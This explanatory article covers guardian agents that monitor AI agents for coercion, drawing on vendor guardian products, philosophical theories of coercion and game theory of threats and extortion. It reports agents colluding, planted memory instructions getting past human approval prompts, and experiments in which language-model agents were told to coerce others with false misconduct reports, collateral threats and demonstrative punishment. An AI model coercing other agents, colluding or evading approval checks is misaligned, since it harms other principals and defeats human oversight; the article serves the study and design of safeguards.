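# Guardian agents that detect and restrain coercion among AI agents

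## What are guardian agents, and why might a population of AI agents need them?

A guardian agent is an AI agent that watches other AI agents and intervenes when they break a rule. The rule can cover data security, spending limits or company policy. It can also forbid coercion, which roughly means getting another agent to do something by threatening to make it worse off if it refuses. Software companies already sell guardians for security and policy. Guardians against coercion are still mostly a proposal, and the case for them rests on what happens when agents that work for different people have to share the same space.

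### Agents and their principals

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by sending messages and taking actions. A system that books a lorry, pays the toll and changes the route when a road closes is an agent, whereas a chatbot that answers a question about delivery times hardly is. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on vast amounts of text, and use tools to interact with the outside world. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists web searches, running code and operating other software among those tools.

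An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. One agent may have to satisfy several parties at once. *Governing AI Agent Behavior*, a Microsoft research report (Copty, Haiby and Hen, 2026), points out that an agent can follow its user's instructions and still violate what its developer or the user's organisation intended.

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. Suppose a firm has one agent that reads invoices, another that checks them and a third that pays them. All three serve the same owner, so if one obstructs another, something has malfunctioned, and the firm can rewrite or switch off any of them. Agents that serve different owners can conflict without any malfunction, since each may be doing exactly what its owner asked. Neither owner can switch off the other's agent. *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*,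 from the research and advisory firm Gartner, forecasts the spread of multi-agent systems that cross organisational boundaries. However, Bădică and colleagues relay a complaint from established researchers that many LLM systems labelled "multi-agent" lack genuine autonomy and sophisticated social interaction. Coercion does not arise between agents that are little more than steps in one program.

A dispute over a loading dock is a small example of coercion between agents. Two rival delivery firms share the dock, and each has an agent, A and B respectively, that arranges its deliveries there. B holds a slot that A wants. A demands the slot and threatens to file a false misconduct report against B if B refuses. The dock's owner, who works for neither firm, runs a guardian agent, G.

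The dock's owner could test each agent before letting it in. This would help with agents that are faulty on their own, but less with behaviour that appears only when agents meet. In experiments with a simulated marketplace, Microsoft researchers found that agents quickly shared information and coordinated, and that failures spread just as quickly. They concluded that the reliability of a single agent does not predict the behaviour of a network, and went on to probe a live internal platform of more than 100 agents for weaknesses. The marketplace finding isn't evidence of coercion, but it gives reason to doubt that testing A and B separately would show how they treat each other.

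### Payoffs, equilibria and repeated meetings

The standard terms for describing such conflicts come from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Three of these terms are needed here.

A payoff is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a party. For an AI agent, the number reflects how well the outcome serves the goal its principal gave it. An agent can have payoffs without wanting or fearing anything as a person would.

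An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two warehouse robots meet in a narrow aisle. If both keep right, they pass smoothly and each gets a payoff of 1. If both keep left, they also pass, but the floor is rough on that side and each gets 0.5. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they block each other and each gets 0. Both keeping right is an equilibrium. Both keeping left is also an equilibrium, because a robot that switched sides alone would fall from 0.5 to 0. The robots can therefore stay stuck in the worse arrangement even though each is responding sensibly to the other. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily the best outcome, and a habit of giving in to threats could be stable in the same way.

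Repeated interaction means that the same parties meet again and can respond to what happened last time. Imagine two agents that swap traffic data every day, a trade worth 2 points a day to each. One of them could pass on bad data and gain an extra 5 points that day. If its partner then stops trading for good, the cheat loses 2 points on every later day. After three days it has lost 6 points, more than it gained. If only two days of trading had remained after the cheat, it would have lost only 4 points and come out ahead. Repeated interaction can therefore keep agents honest without an enforcer, provided they expect to keep meeting and can recognise each other.

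Guardians may still be needed because repeated interaction can also reward a reputation for carrying out threats. An agent that deals with the same partners for months may find it worthwhile to carry out one threat, even at a loss to itself, because the next ten partners will then give in without resisting. Rival agents at a shared dock meet often, so repetition could either discourage coercion among them or encourage it.

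### Where the guardian stands

A guardian can detect coercion only from what it can observe. If G can read only the booking record, it sees that B gave up a slot and A took it, but a friendly swap would leave the same record. If G can also read the messages that A and B exchange through the dock's system, it can see the threat, unless A sent it through some other channel. This access improves detection, but it requires two competing firms to let the dock's owner read their agents' messages.

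G might be able to hold back A's message, undo the transfer of the slot or suspend A from the dock, or it might only be able to alert a person. The consultancy Deloitte describes whether a guardian acts on its own or escalates to human oversight as a design choice that depends on how complex or ambiguous the case is. Deloitte also distinguishes guardians built into an application from those that stand apart from it. A separate guardian seems better for a dispute between rivals, because one built into A would belong to A's owner, and B's owner would have little reason to trust it.

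The guardian, G, gets its authority from the dock's owner, who can make obedience to G a condition of using the dock. That authority covers only the dock, so G has no standing to act if A threatens B over a parking space across town. Being appointed by the owner also doesn't make G neutral. The owner presumably wants full bays and few complaints, and might not care much which firm gets which slot.

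The usual reasons for giving this job to an AI agent instead of a person are speed and volume. Terrell Cox, a security executive at Microsoft, has described the company as already operating among hundreds of thousands of agents, and no team of people could read everything they send. Some evidence also suggests that human approval works badly as a safeguard. A summary of the company's 2026 Digital Defense Report, on Microsoft's *securing ai* page, mentions security tests in which people ignored approval prompts, or in which instructions planted in an agent's memory bypassed the prompts. Microsoft sells the alternative to human review, so its enthusiasm warrants some skepticism, but reading every message would indeed be difficult.

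### From norm enforcement to a product category

Research on multi-agent systems is decades older than the LLM. In the classic systems, as Bădică and colleagues describe them, programmers wrote out each agent's beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. Early researchers studied negotiation, cooperation and how norms, or shared rules of conduct, emerge. Open systems could admit agents written by strangers, so designers couldn't assume that every agent would obey the norms. Some designers assigned enforcement to dedicated agents that monitored messages between agents, compared them with the written norms and penalised breaches. In electronic institutions, a family of designs from around 2000, every outside agent had to communicate through a "governor" that let through only the messages the rules allowed at that point.

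These enforcers had an easier task than G. Classic agents typically exchanged messages in formal languages with a fixed set of message types, so a program could check each message against a rule. LLM agents talk to one another in ordinary language, which Bădică and colleagues describe as very flexible but inherently prone to ambiguity. A could phrase its threat as a polite notice that it may have to file a report. A list of forbidden message types would not catch that, which is a good reason for the guardian to use a language model too.

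The term "guardian agent" is much newer. IT Brew, a trade publication, credits Gartner with coining it. In a press release of June 2025, Gartner (2025) defined guardian agents as AI-based technologies that support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI, and sorted them by use. Reviewers check what an AI system produces for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors observe and track what agents do, so that a person or another AI system can follow up. Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions automatically while the agents are running. At the loading dock, a reviewer might examine A's misconduct report for errors, a monitor would log the exchange with B, and a protector could stop the slot from changing hands. (Gartner's "monitor" is a whole agent. The word also has a narrower use, for the part of any guardian that observes and judges, as distinct from the part that intervenes.)

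Gartner's other article presents much the same functions as stages of growth, from quality control to observation to protection. In the protection stage, the guardian is supposed to detect and shut down a rogue system before it does harm. The article's wide-ranging examples include a guardian that lets parents check that a newly licensed teenager has reached the planned destination.

Gartner's 2025 release predicted that guardians would make up at least 10 to 15 per cent of the agentic AI market by 2030. According to later figures in IT Brew, businesses were spending less than 1 per cent of their AI agent budgets on guardians, and Gartner expected that share to reach 5 to 7 per cent by 2028. Gartner advises companies on what to buy and named this category itself, so its forecasts are less informative than the figure for current spending.

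Microsoft adopted the name on 19 October 2026, when it announced Guardian Agents as an extension of Project Perception, a security system it had introduced in July. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reported at the July launch that the system was a response to worries about companies deploying agents that could reach sensitive information, use tools and act without waiting for a person's approval. Microsoft promoted the October package under the heading "Agents are your newest insiders". In security, an insider is someone who already has legitimate access and can do damage with it.

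Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the product works. Each agent gets its own identity, separate from that of the employee who uses it, and permissions that cover only its current task and expire when the task ends. The product uses sensors across the company's devices, networks and cloud services to continually estimate the risk each agent poses, based on what the agent can access, how much harm it could do and whether its actions are drifting from what its user or organisation intended.

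As the estimated risk rises, the system tightens its restrictions. It can let an agent read files but not change them, cut its network connections, or require verified human approval. At the highest levels of risk, it can isolate the agent or stop it. Help Net Security gives the example of an expense-processing agent that encounters suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated to its job. The system could remove the agent's permission to approve expenses but still let it review them. People keep control over objectives and consequential decisions.

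Microsoft argues for placing all this outside the watched agent. "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority," wrote Nadim Abdo, a Microsoft vice president, in a post that TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* quotes. A model might bypass controls that are inside it. The same reasoning would apply to A, even though its owner may well have told it to behave.

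### What the products leave out

These guardians protect a company from its own agents and from outsiders who hijack them. Avivah Litan, the Gartner analyst most associated with the idea, told IT Brew that guardians make sure agents "stay on track, do what they're told", resist hijacking and remain constrained in what they can do. Agent A could meet most of these requirements, because its owner told it to get a better slot, nobody has hijacked it, and it is pursuing the slot. The threats listed in Gartner's 2025 release include stolen credentials, fake websites and agents that deviate from their purpose through internal flaws or outside triggers, but not coercion of one agent by another. A's coercion would count as deviation only if its owner had ruled out threats, and an owner who benefits from them may not have.

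Microsoft comes closer in one respect, because it considers dealings between agents. Hayete Gallot, who runs its security business, wrote that agents "will collaborate and collude with other agents to reach their objectives", in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. Collusion is coordination among some agents at the expense of others or of the system's purpose. The dealings she names are voluntary, unlike coercion. Microsoft's controls also cover connections between agents and examine what passes along them for sensitive data and for untrusted instructions that could redirect an agent. A demand backed by a threat is arguably an untrusted instruction, so a filter of this kind might be adapted to catch it. Help Net Security, The Indian Express and TechRadar report no test results for the product, on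 coercion or anything else.

Microsoft's system would face two obstacles at the dock. First, it finds the agents inside one enterprise and applies that enterprise's policies to them, whereas A and B answer to rival firms and the guardian to a third party. Second, permissions are a poor guide to what A has done wrong. A sensible access policy would let A message B, ask for a slot and file misconduct reports, since a dock where nobody could report misconduct would be worse. A's wrongdoing is that it makes the report depend on B's answer and that the report is false. To detect this, G would have to understand the bargain A is proposing and find out what B actually did.

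## What counts as coercion between AI agents?

Agent A's message to B combines a demand (give up the slot) with a consequence (a false misconduct report). The same two parts appear in ordinary business messages such as "Pay the invoice or we stop deliveries" and "Lend me your forklift and I'll cover your Friday run". A guardian that blocked every such message would end all bargaining at the dock, so it needs a way to tell coercion from trade. Philosophers have argued over that difference since 1969, mostly with robbers, employers and governments in mind, but much of their work applies to agents too.

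### Nozick's six conditions

The modern debate began with an essay by Robert Nozick called "Coercion". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, the philosopher Scott Anderson reduces Nozick's account to six conditions. In terms of the dock, A coerces B into giving up the slot if and only if:

1. A aims to stop B from keeping the slot.
2. A communicates a claim to B.
3. According to the claim, if B keeps the slot, A will bring about some consequence that makes keeping it less attractive to B than giving it up.
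4. B finds the claim credible.
5. B gives up the slot.
6. Part of B's reason for giving it up is to make the consequence less likely.

On Nozick's account, coercion works through the target's choice. If A tampered with the booking record and took the slot, B would have chosen nothing, so A would not have coerced it. Older writers, and a few recent ones such as Grant Lamond, also count direct force as coercion. This disagreement matters little for a guardian, because the dock needs a rule against tampering anyway and G can enforce that rule without a theory of coercion.

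The fifth condition causes more trouble because it requires coercion to succeed. If B refuses, A has only attempted it. Most later philosophers agree with Nozick here, but Anderson points out that success may sometimes depend on the target's mood. Similarly, an agent that runs on a language model can give in to a message on one run and refuse it on the next. A guardian that waited for B's answer would also act only after the slot had been transferred. It makes more sense for G to look at the attempt, which some authors call "coerciveness" to distinguish it from completed coercion.

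The sixth condition requires knowing B's reasons, which are hard to observe. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested coercion between language-model agents and found that targets that approved a request after a threat never gave the threat as their reason. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson uses the label "coercee-focused" for accounts like Nozick's, which explain coercion by how the target's situation changes. G can read A's demands but has much less access to B's reasons, so a definition based mainly on the coercer's conduct would suit it better.

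### Threats, offers and the baseline

Nozick's third condition is too broad, because an offer of money for the slot also makes keeping it less attractive than giving it up. Anderson gives the example of "your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a pharmaceutical company selling a life-saving drug.

The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the proposal with a baseline, the situation the target would be in without it. Every conditional proposal attaches one consequence to compliance and another to refusal. If the consequence the target likes less would leave it worse off than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. Otherwise, it is an offer.

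Suppose the slot is worth 10 points to B and a false report would take 30 points from B. At the baseline, B keeps the slot and has a clean record, so it has 10 points. If B refuses A's demand, it gets 10 − 30 = −20. If it gives in, it gets 0. B does better by giving in, but A has still made a threat, because refusing would leave B 30 points below the baseline. Now suppose A offers 15 points for the slot and says nothing about reports. This is an offer, because B gets 15 if it accepts and stays at its baseline of 10 if it refuses.

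A could also combine the two by offering B 15 points if it agrees and threatening a false report if it doesn't. Philosophers call this a "throffer". Agreeing would leave B with 15 points, more than it had, but refusing would still leave it at −20, so the proposal counts as a threat. A guardian that only checked whether B came out ahead would miss the threat.

All of this depends on choosing the right baseline, which Nozick described as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean what people predict or what they may rightly demand, and his best-known example separates the two meanings. A slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The owner is offering an improvement on what usually happens, but he is threatening a beating if the baseline is how anyone ought to be treated. Most people would say that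 the slave who complies has been coerced.

The same problem could easily arise at the dock. Suppose A has filed a false report against B every Monday for three months, then offers to skip one week's report in exchange for the slot. A guardian that had learned what is normal from the dock's logs would class the offer as a favour. Any detector that looks for departures from past behaviour would have the same weakness, because the longer the coercion lasts, the more ordinary it looks.

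When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the target prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. Michael Gorr argued that the target's preferences should control the baseline in every case. Anderson objects that people can prefer almost anything. Customers would like free electricity, and on this view a company that cuts off those who don't pay would seem to be coercing them. The objection is stronger for AI agents, whose preferences come from their owners' instructions. B's owner could tell B to treat every slot at the dock as rightfully its own, and any competing booking would then look like a threat.

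Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) became the standard work on the subject, used what the target is entitled to as the baseline. He set two requirements. First, the proposer must indicate that if the target refuses, it will make the target worse off than the target ought to be, which often means violating the target's rights. Second, the target must have no reasonable choice but to give in. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, though the same threat might not excuse a murder. At the dock, a threatened false report might leave B no reasonable choice but to give up a slot, but it would hardly justify disabling the fire alarm.

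People often disagree about who is entitled to what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* raises the case of someone who finds a drowning person and demands an exorbitant sum for an easy rescue. On an entitlement baseline, this is neither a threat nor coercion if the drowning person has no right to be rescued, which many readers will find hard to accept. The dock's owner, however, can write down who may use which bay and what counts as a false report. That makes an entitlement baseline more practical for G, but it also makes the baseline depend on the owner's choices. If the rules gave A's firm first claim on every slot, A could push B out of its bay and G would not count it as coercion.

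### Deterring and compelling

Writing about military strategy in *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to keep someone from starting something ("Book the eight o'clock slot and I'll report you"), from what he called compellence, which uses a threat to make someone act ("Give me your eight o'clock slot or I'll report you"). Philosophers disagree about whether both count as coercion. Nozick words his conditions for coercion in terms of preventing an action, but Anderson reads them as covering both kinds of threat. David Miller would reserve the word "coercion" for inducing someone to act.

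Schelling observed that a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely and the target complies by doing nothing, whereas a threat that compels action needs a deadline, since the target could otherwise postpone forever, and compliance is visible. When agent A compels agent B to hand over a slot, the transfer appears in the booking record, but when A deters B from booking, the record shows only an empty line where B's booking might have been. A guardian that starts from suspicious transfers would catch the forced transfer but miss the deterred booking.

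Deterrence isn't always defensive. A could use it to keep a competitor such as B away from the best bays, and B could use it by telling A that it will complain to G if A files a false report. Telling these cases apart requires the entitlement baseline, because B has a right to book an open bay and A has no right to file false reports.

### What an AI agent has to lose

Smith and colleagues define coercion between AI agents through incentives, which avoids the unresolved question of whether an AI agent can suffer. In their definition, an agent coerces another when it "manipulates the incentives associated with a target agent's options" by threatening and imposing penalties, and the target changes its behaviour to avoid or reduce them. This is possible because the target has "functional dependencies": tasks to complete, tools it relies on and performance scores that others can lower.

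Coercion differs from persuasion and deception. Persuasion uses arguments or framing to change what the target prefers, and deception gives it false beliefs. Under coercion, the target may keep the same beliefs and still want to refuse, but refusing now has worse consequences. In practice the three often mix. For example, a coercer can lie about the target's alternatives so that giving in seems to be the only option.

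In one of Smith and colleagues' test environments, two assistants negotiate a meeting time for their principals, and the coercing assistant has two extra tools. It can file a misconduct report that may get the other assistant slowed down, suspended or deregistered, and it can add a critical review to the professional record of the other assistant's principal. In another environment, repeated delay reports trigger a formal review of the target's role. The researchers originally planned to let the coercer revoke the target's tool access or limit its tool calls in a data-protection review. Practitioners they consulted called this unrealistic, because real organisations keep such permissions separate, and suggested deadlines, escalation to superiors and damage to reputation instead. If the practitioners are right, filing a misconduct report is a more typical way for one agent to coerce another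 than cutting off its tools.

The harm can also fall on people. One environment includes an early-career researcher whose tenure depends on a publication, and the coercing agent can put her position at risk. Smith and colleagues look for four techniques: these "collateral" threats, conditional threats, escalation, and "demonstrative punishment", in which the agent does harm to show what it can do. A definition that counted only losses to B would exclude threats against B's owner or a driver.

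Their definition lacks a baseline, so it also covers a higher price or a refusal to lend a forklift, since both are costs that an agent would be motivated to avoid. The omission did little harm in their experiments, where they explicitly told one agent to use coercive threats, but G would have to judge messages from agents whose instructions it doesn't know. Joel Feinberg's account of coercion has a related problem. He measured coercion by the pressure on the target, so someone with a dire fear of being patted on the back would be coerced by a threat to pat them. An agent with a badly designed performance score could be just as sensitive to something trivial.

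An earlier definition, in London and Heidari's *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), includes the missing part. The paper is about what AI systems do to people, and it uses "agent" only for human beings. It builds on the capability approach, a theory in ethics and economics that judges how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be. It represents a person's freedom as a set Q of outcomes b = f(x; s, c), where x is the person's resources, s is the conditions of their society, c is characteristics such as health and skills, and f is a way of using the resources. Q contains every outcome the person could reach by some available choice of x and f.

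In this model, someone coerces a person by using force or by threatening to replace Q with a set Q′ that the person regards as worse in some respect. The coercer must also have no independent right to impose that restriction.

The idea of a shrinking set of options fits the dock example well. Before A's message, B could keep the slot and have a clean record. Now it can either keep the slot and have a false report against it, or give up the slot to keep its record clean. A has removed the option B's owner most wanted. Feinberg similarly described coercers as taking control of the target's options and removing the option of refusing without penalty.

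Other parts of the model transfer less well. London and Heidari argue that coercion is wrong largely because it damages people's life plans. B has a delivery schedule rather than a life plan, and a schedule isn't owed moral respect. If A's threat wrongs anyone, the more obvious victim is B's owner. London and Heidari also say they don't intend their model for automated compliance checks, and they expect such use to raise both ethical and technical difficulties. That caution applies to any guardian that uses these definitions as a test, although the dock's narrow set of rights should be easier to assess than a human life.

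### A test for the guardian

The following suggested test combines parts of these accounts and is not an established standard. G would treat a proposal from A to B as coercive if it meets four conditions.

1. **A conditional demand.** A makes its own future conduct depend on what B chooses. "I'm going to report you", with nothing asked in return, may be hostile, but it gives B no way to avoid the report by complying.

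2. **An outcome below the baseline if B refuses.** The baseline is what the dock's ordinary rules of use give B: the slots it has booked, access to the dock and a record free of false reports. Losses to B's owner or to third parties count too. The baseline leaves out the dock's penalties, for a reason that becomes clear when G itself makes a threat.

3. **Control over that outcome.** A can bring the outcome about or prevent it, or B has good reason to think so. Smith and colleagues cite Schelling's phrase "the power to hurt" and argue that a threat without it is only a persuasive statement. For a guardian that seems too narrow. If B reasonably believes a bluff, it faces the same decision as it would with a real threat, and Feinberg's account makes room for bluffing.

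4. **Evidence that A intends the cost to change B's choice.** A useful check is whether the act would serve A's goal even if B could not respond to it. Filing a false report takes effort and gets A nothing unless B or some later target gives in. Recording that a code review is holding up a release, on the other hand, serves a purpose whether or not the reviewer reacts. Some agents in the experiments did exactly this when told to coerce, and Smith and colleagues judge the step "at most ambiguously coercive".

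The test leaves out Nozick's requirement that B gives in, so that G can act before that happens. It also leaves out Wertheimer's requirement that B has no reasonable alternative, because a threat that B could easily ignore is still a threat. Its weakness is instead a reason for G to respond mildly.

### Six cases at the dock

The table shows the test's results for six things A might do. It includes both baselines because they give different results in most of the hard cases.

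| What A does | Is refusal worse than what usually happens? | Is refusal worse than what B is entitled to? | Does A control the outcome? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens a false report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Coercion |
| Threatens a true report | Only if A would otherwise have kept quiet | No | Yes | Not coercion under the test, but a reason for a separate rule |
| Warns of a penalty | No | No | No | Not coercion |
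| Refuses to trade | Not unless A has traded regularly | Not unless A has promised to | Yes | Not coercion |
| Asks a monopoly price | Depends on earlier prices | Not unless A has wrongly blocked the alternatives | Yes | Usually hard bargaining |
| Makes a polite request after past punishments | Not if punishment has become routine | Yes | Yes | Coercion if the record supports the link |

The false report is an easy case in principle, although G still has to find out that the report is false. Suppose instead that B really did overstay in a bay last week, and A threatens to report it unless B gives up the slot. B has no right to be free of true reports, so the report wouldn't put B below the entitlement baseline. Mitchell Berman's view of wrongful coercion leads to the same verdict, because he judges a threat by whether carrying it out would be wrong, and reporting an overstay isn't wrong.

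Most people would nevertheless call this blackmail. Stephen White explains the unease by arguing that the blackmailer makes the target responsible for preventing something that should not be its responsibility. The dock's owner also has a more practical objection. If B gives A a slot in exchange for silence, the owner never learns about the overstay, and the deal comes close to collusion against the dock. The owner could address both problems with a separate rule that an agent may threaten a true report only to end or repair the misconduct it concerns. A could then tell B to leave the bay or face a report, but it couldn't use the threat to get an unrelated slot.

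Warnings look like threats because they also link B's choice to something bad. "If you stay past nine, the owner will fine you" is a warning as long as A has no say over the fine. The polite wording that A might use, that it "may have to file a report", is harder. G could check whether giving A the slot would make the report go away. If the dock obliges every agent to report overstays, it wouldn't, and A is only passing on a rule. If A would drop the matter once it had the slot, the outcome was under A's control all along. (An invented fine would be deception.)

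A refusal to trade usually leaves B no worse off. If A won't lend its forklift unless it gets the slot, B is where it would have been if A had never mentioned the forklift. The case is harder to judge if A has lent the forklift every morning for a year. Nozick discussed a drug dealer who refuses to supply an addicted regular customer unless the customer assaults someone. The customer would prefer the usual supply, so by Nozick's rule this is a threat, although hardly anyone would say the customer has a right to the drugs. Harry Frankfurt objected to relying on the usual course of events at all. According to a lecture handout, *Coercion* (2026), his example was a merchant who raises his prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made a poorer offer. The test follows Frankfurt on this point. If the dock's owner wanted to protect agents that depend on regular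 favours, it could require a few days' notice before such an arrangement ends, which would turn B's expectation into an entitlement.

Monopoly makes refusal more painful but doesn't necessarily change the baseline. Suppose A controls the only charging point for electric lorries and asks ten times the normal price, and B can't finish its route without a charge. Joan McGregor would look at the imbalance of power. She thinks a stronger party can coerce a weaker one if the weaker party depends on it and faces a serious harm that the stronger party can influence, and the stronger party takes advantage of this. David Zimmerman would ask how B came to have no alternative. In his example, an employer offers starvation wages to people stranded on an island and prevents them from building boats. Zimmerman counts the offer as coercive because he sets the baseline at what the islanders would have without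 that interference.

Anderson suggests calling the offer exploitative and locating any coercion in whatever keeps the islanders from leaving. This approach works better for a guardian. If A had disabled the other chargers, G could act on the sabotage. If A simply owns the only charger, the dock may need a price cap, but treating a high price as coercion would require G to decide whether every price is fair. Philosophers have long disagreed over the same question about employment. *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that the claim that employers coerce workers into accepting jobs is false on theories that tie coercion to threats. London and Heidari lean the other way, suggesting that firms controlling essential online gateways could coerce users by demanding private data in return for access.

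The last case contains no explicit threat. B has refused A three times, and a false report followed within the hour each time. None followed the twenty times B agreed. Now A asks, "Could I have the eight o'clock slot?" Nozick's second condition requires A to communicate a claim about the consequences, and this message contains none. London and Heidari allow for implicit threats, such as when an older person knows that refusing unwanted surveillance would mean losing a relative's help. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, opposes the approach that began with Nozick. He associates coercion with the power to enforce decisions about what others do, which covers long-standing threats such as the criminal law even when no particular act can be traced to them.

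G can infer the conditional demand from the history of reports, even though the message doesn't state it. To do this, G must remember earlier dealings and see more than one conversation at a time. It also risks unfairness, because an agent that punished a refusal once might never again be able to make an ordinary request without G treating it as coercion. A could be allowed to cancel the implication by stating that B is free to refuse, provided that A files no report when B refuses.

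### When the guardian makes the threat

Suppose G announces that any agent that files a false report will lose access to the dock for a week. G has made its own conduct depend on what A does. If A files a false report, it loses access that the ordinary rules of use give it. G controls that access and makes the announcement to change A's behaviour. The announcement, a deterrent threat in Schelling's terms, therefore meets all four conditions, and G would have to flag itself.

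Adding the penalties to the baseline would avoid this, but only by moving the problem into the definition of A's rights, which would then implicitly include G's authority to punish. A would have a right to use the dock only while it obeyed the rules, so a suspension would take away nothing A was entitled to. Anderson similarly objects that Wertheimer and others who build rights into the definition of coercion struggle to explain how coercion, such as law enforcement, could ever be justified. London and Heidari's definition runs into a similar difficulty. It applies only where the coercer has no independent right to impose the restriction, yet in a footnote they describe prison officials as justifiably coercing inmates because the officials do have such a right.

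It seems better to leave the penalties out of the baseline and admit that G coerces, so that its threats still need a justification. Political philosophers have long said something similar about the state. Aquinas held that the power to coerce belongs to the whole people or a public authority, not to private individuals, though he allowed the head of a household a lesser form of it. Kant granted that coercion hinders freedom, but thought it rightful when it stops someone from hindering others' freedom.

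A rule that banned all coercion at the dock would therefore also ban the threats needed to enforce it. The owner has to specify who may threaten whom, with what penalties and for which conduct. For example, G might be allowed to suspend agents for false reports and tampering, but not for asking high prices. Other agents might be allowed to threaten to report a real breach to G, within the limits on true reports. The exemption should cover particular threats, not everything G does. If G told B to hand its slot to the owner's favourite firm or lose access for a week, it would be coercing B without permission, just as A did.

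## When does coercion pay, and how does a guardian change that?

Whether A gains from threatening B depends on what each would lose and what B expects to happen if it refuses. Suppose both agents start at 0 points. If B gives in, it loses 4 points to A. If B refuses and A files the false report, B loses 10 points and A loses 1 for fabricating the report. If B refuses and A does nothing, both stay at 0.

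### A threat that A would not carry out

Suppose A and B meet only once, both know these numbers, and each picks whatever earns it more points. Once B has refused, A can file the report and lose 1, or drop the matter and lose nothing, so it drops the matter. B can work this out in advance, so the threat isn't credible and B refuses. A can foresee the refusal, so it has nothing to gain from making the threat.

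There is also a second equilibrium, in which B always gives in and A's strategy is to file a report after any refusal. A gets 4 and can't do better. B loses 4, but it would lose 10 if it refused. Game theorists usually discard this equilibrium because it depends on a report that A would not actually file if B refused. An agent that has merely learned to give in could still get stuck there, because it never refuses and so never discovers that A is bluffing.

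B can do better by giving in even when it isn't sure A will carry out the threat. If B thinks A will file the report with probability p, B loses 10p points on average by refusing and 4 by giving in, so giving in is better whenever p is above 0.4. That threshold falls as the threatened loss grows. If B would lose 40 points from the report, it would be indifferent at a probability of 0.1.

### Commitment and reputation

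A can make its threat credible by giving up the choice to back down. Its owner might write a script that files the report automatically at noon unless B has given A the slot, and let B inspect the script. B now loses 4 points if it gives in and 10 if it doesn't, so it gives in, and A gains 4 points without losing any by filing a report. This kind of commitment is easier for software than for people, who can always change their minds. But it works only if B can see the commitment and A can't secretly undo it, for example by editing the script just before noon.

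B can commit too. If B's owner has visibly programmed it to refuse every demand, A would only lose a point by threatening it, so A does better to leave B alone. The danger is that both commit before either has seen what the other did. Then B refuses, the script files the report, and A ends up at −1 and B at −10, the worst result for each.

A may accept that risk. If a fraction r of its targets have committed to refusing and A can't tell which, a committed threat earns A an average of 4(1 − r) − r = 4 − 5r, which is positive when r is below 0.8. A few agents committed to refusing therefore don't protect the others, and they protect themselves only if A can recognise them.

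Reputation can have the same effect as commitment. A loses 1 point by carrying out a threat and gains 4 from a later surrender, so it benefits from carrying out the threat if that raises the chance of a single later surrender by more than 25 percentage points. B could instead build a reputation for refusing. It loses 10 points by refusing rather than 4 by surrendering, but if A then stops making demands, B recovers the extra 6 after two avoided demands. If A keeps making demands, B does badly, because it loses ten times as much as A with each refusal.

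A reputation also depends on some uncertainty. If both agents know which meeting will be their last, A's threat at that meeting is as empty as it would be in a single encounter. A then has no reputation worth protecting at the meeting before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. This reasoning fails if nobody knows when the dealings will end, or if B suspects that A might file reports even when doing so hurts A. An AI agent can easily have that suspicion, because B can't read the instructions that A's owner gave A.

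### Extortion without a threat

An agent can also enforce unequal terms through its pattern of moves, without sending any message. The best-known example is in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For the two agents from earlier that swap traffic data every day, cooperating would mean passing on good data. Each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

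Until 2012, researchers generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair share out of the repeated version of this game. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist. They called them "zero-determinant" strategies, after the mathematics in their proof. A player using one can impose a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores, no matter how the other plays. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, write the extortionate kind as

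P_I − P = χ(P_II − P)

Here P_I is the extortioner's average score, P_II is the other player's, and P is the score when both defect, which is 1 in this example. The number χ (chi) is greater than 1. A player's surplus is whatever it earns above 1. With χ = 3, the extortioner's surplus is always three times the other player's.

A only needs to remember the previous round to use the strategy. In one version with χ = 3, derived from the equations in Hilbe and colleagues' paper, A cooperates with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only B defected, 7/26 after only A defected, and never after both defected. If B cooperates every day, A cooperates on 7 days out of 11 and defects on the other 4. A then averages about 3.73 points and B about 1.91, which gives surpluses of 2.73 and 0.91. If B always defects instead, both end up with 1 point. No strategy earns B more than constant cooperation,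 so a B that adjusts its play towards higher scores will drift into cooperating, and A will take most of the surplus.

B could still refuse on principle. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Refusing would lower B's score by 0.91 points a day and A's by 2.73, so B has considerable leverage if it understands the situation. At the dock, however, refusing hurts B much more than A.

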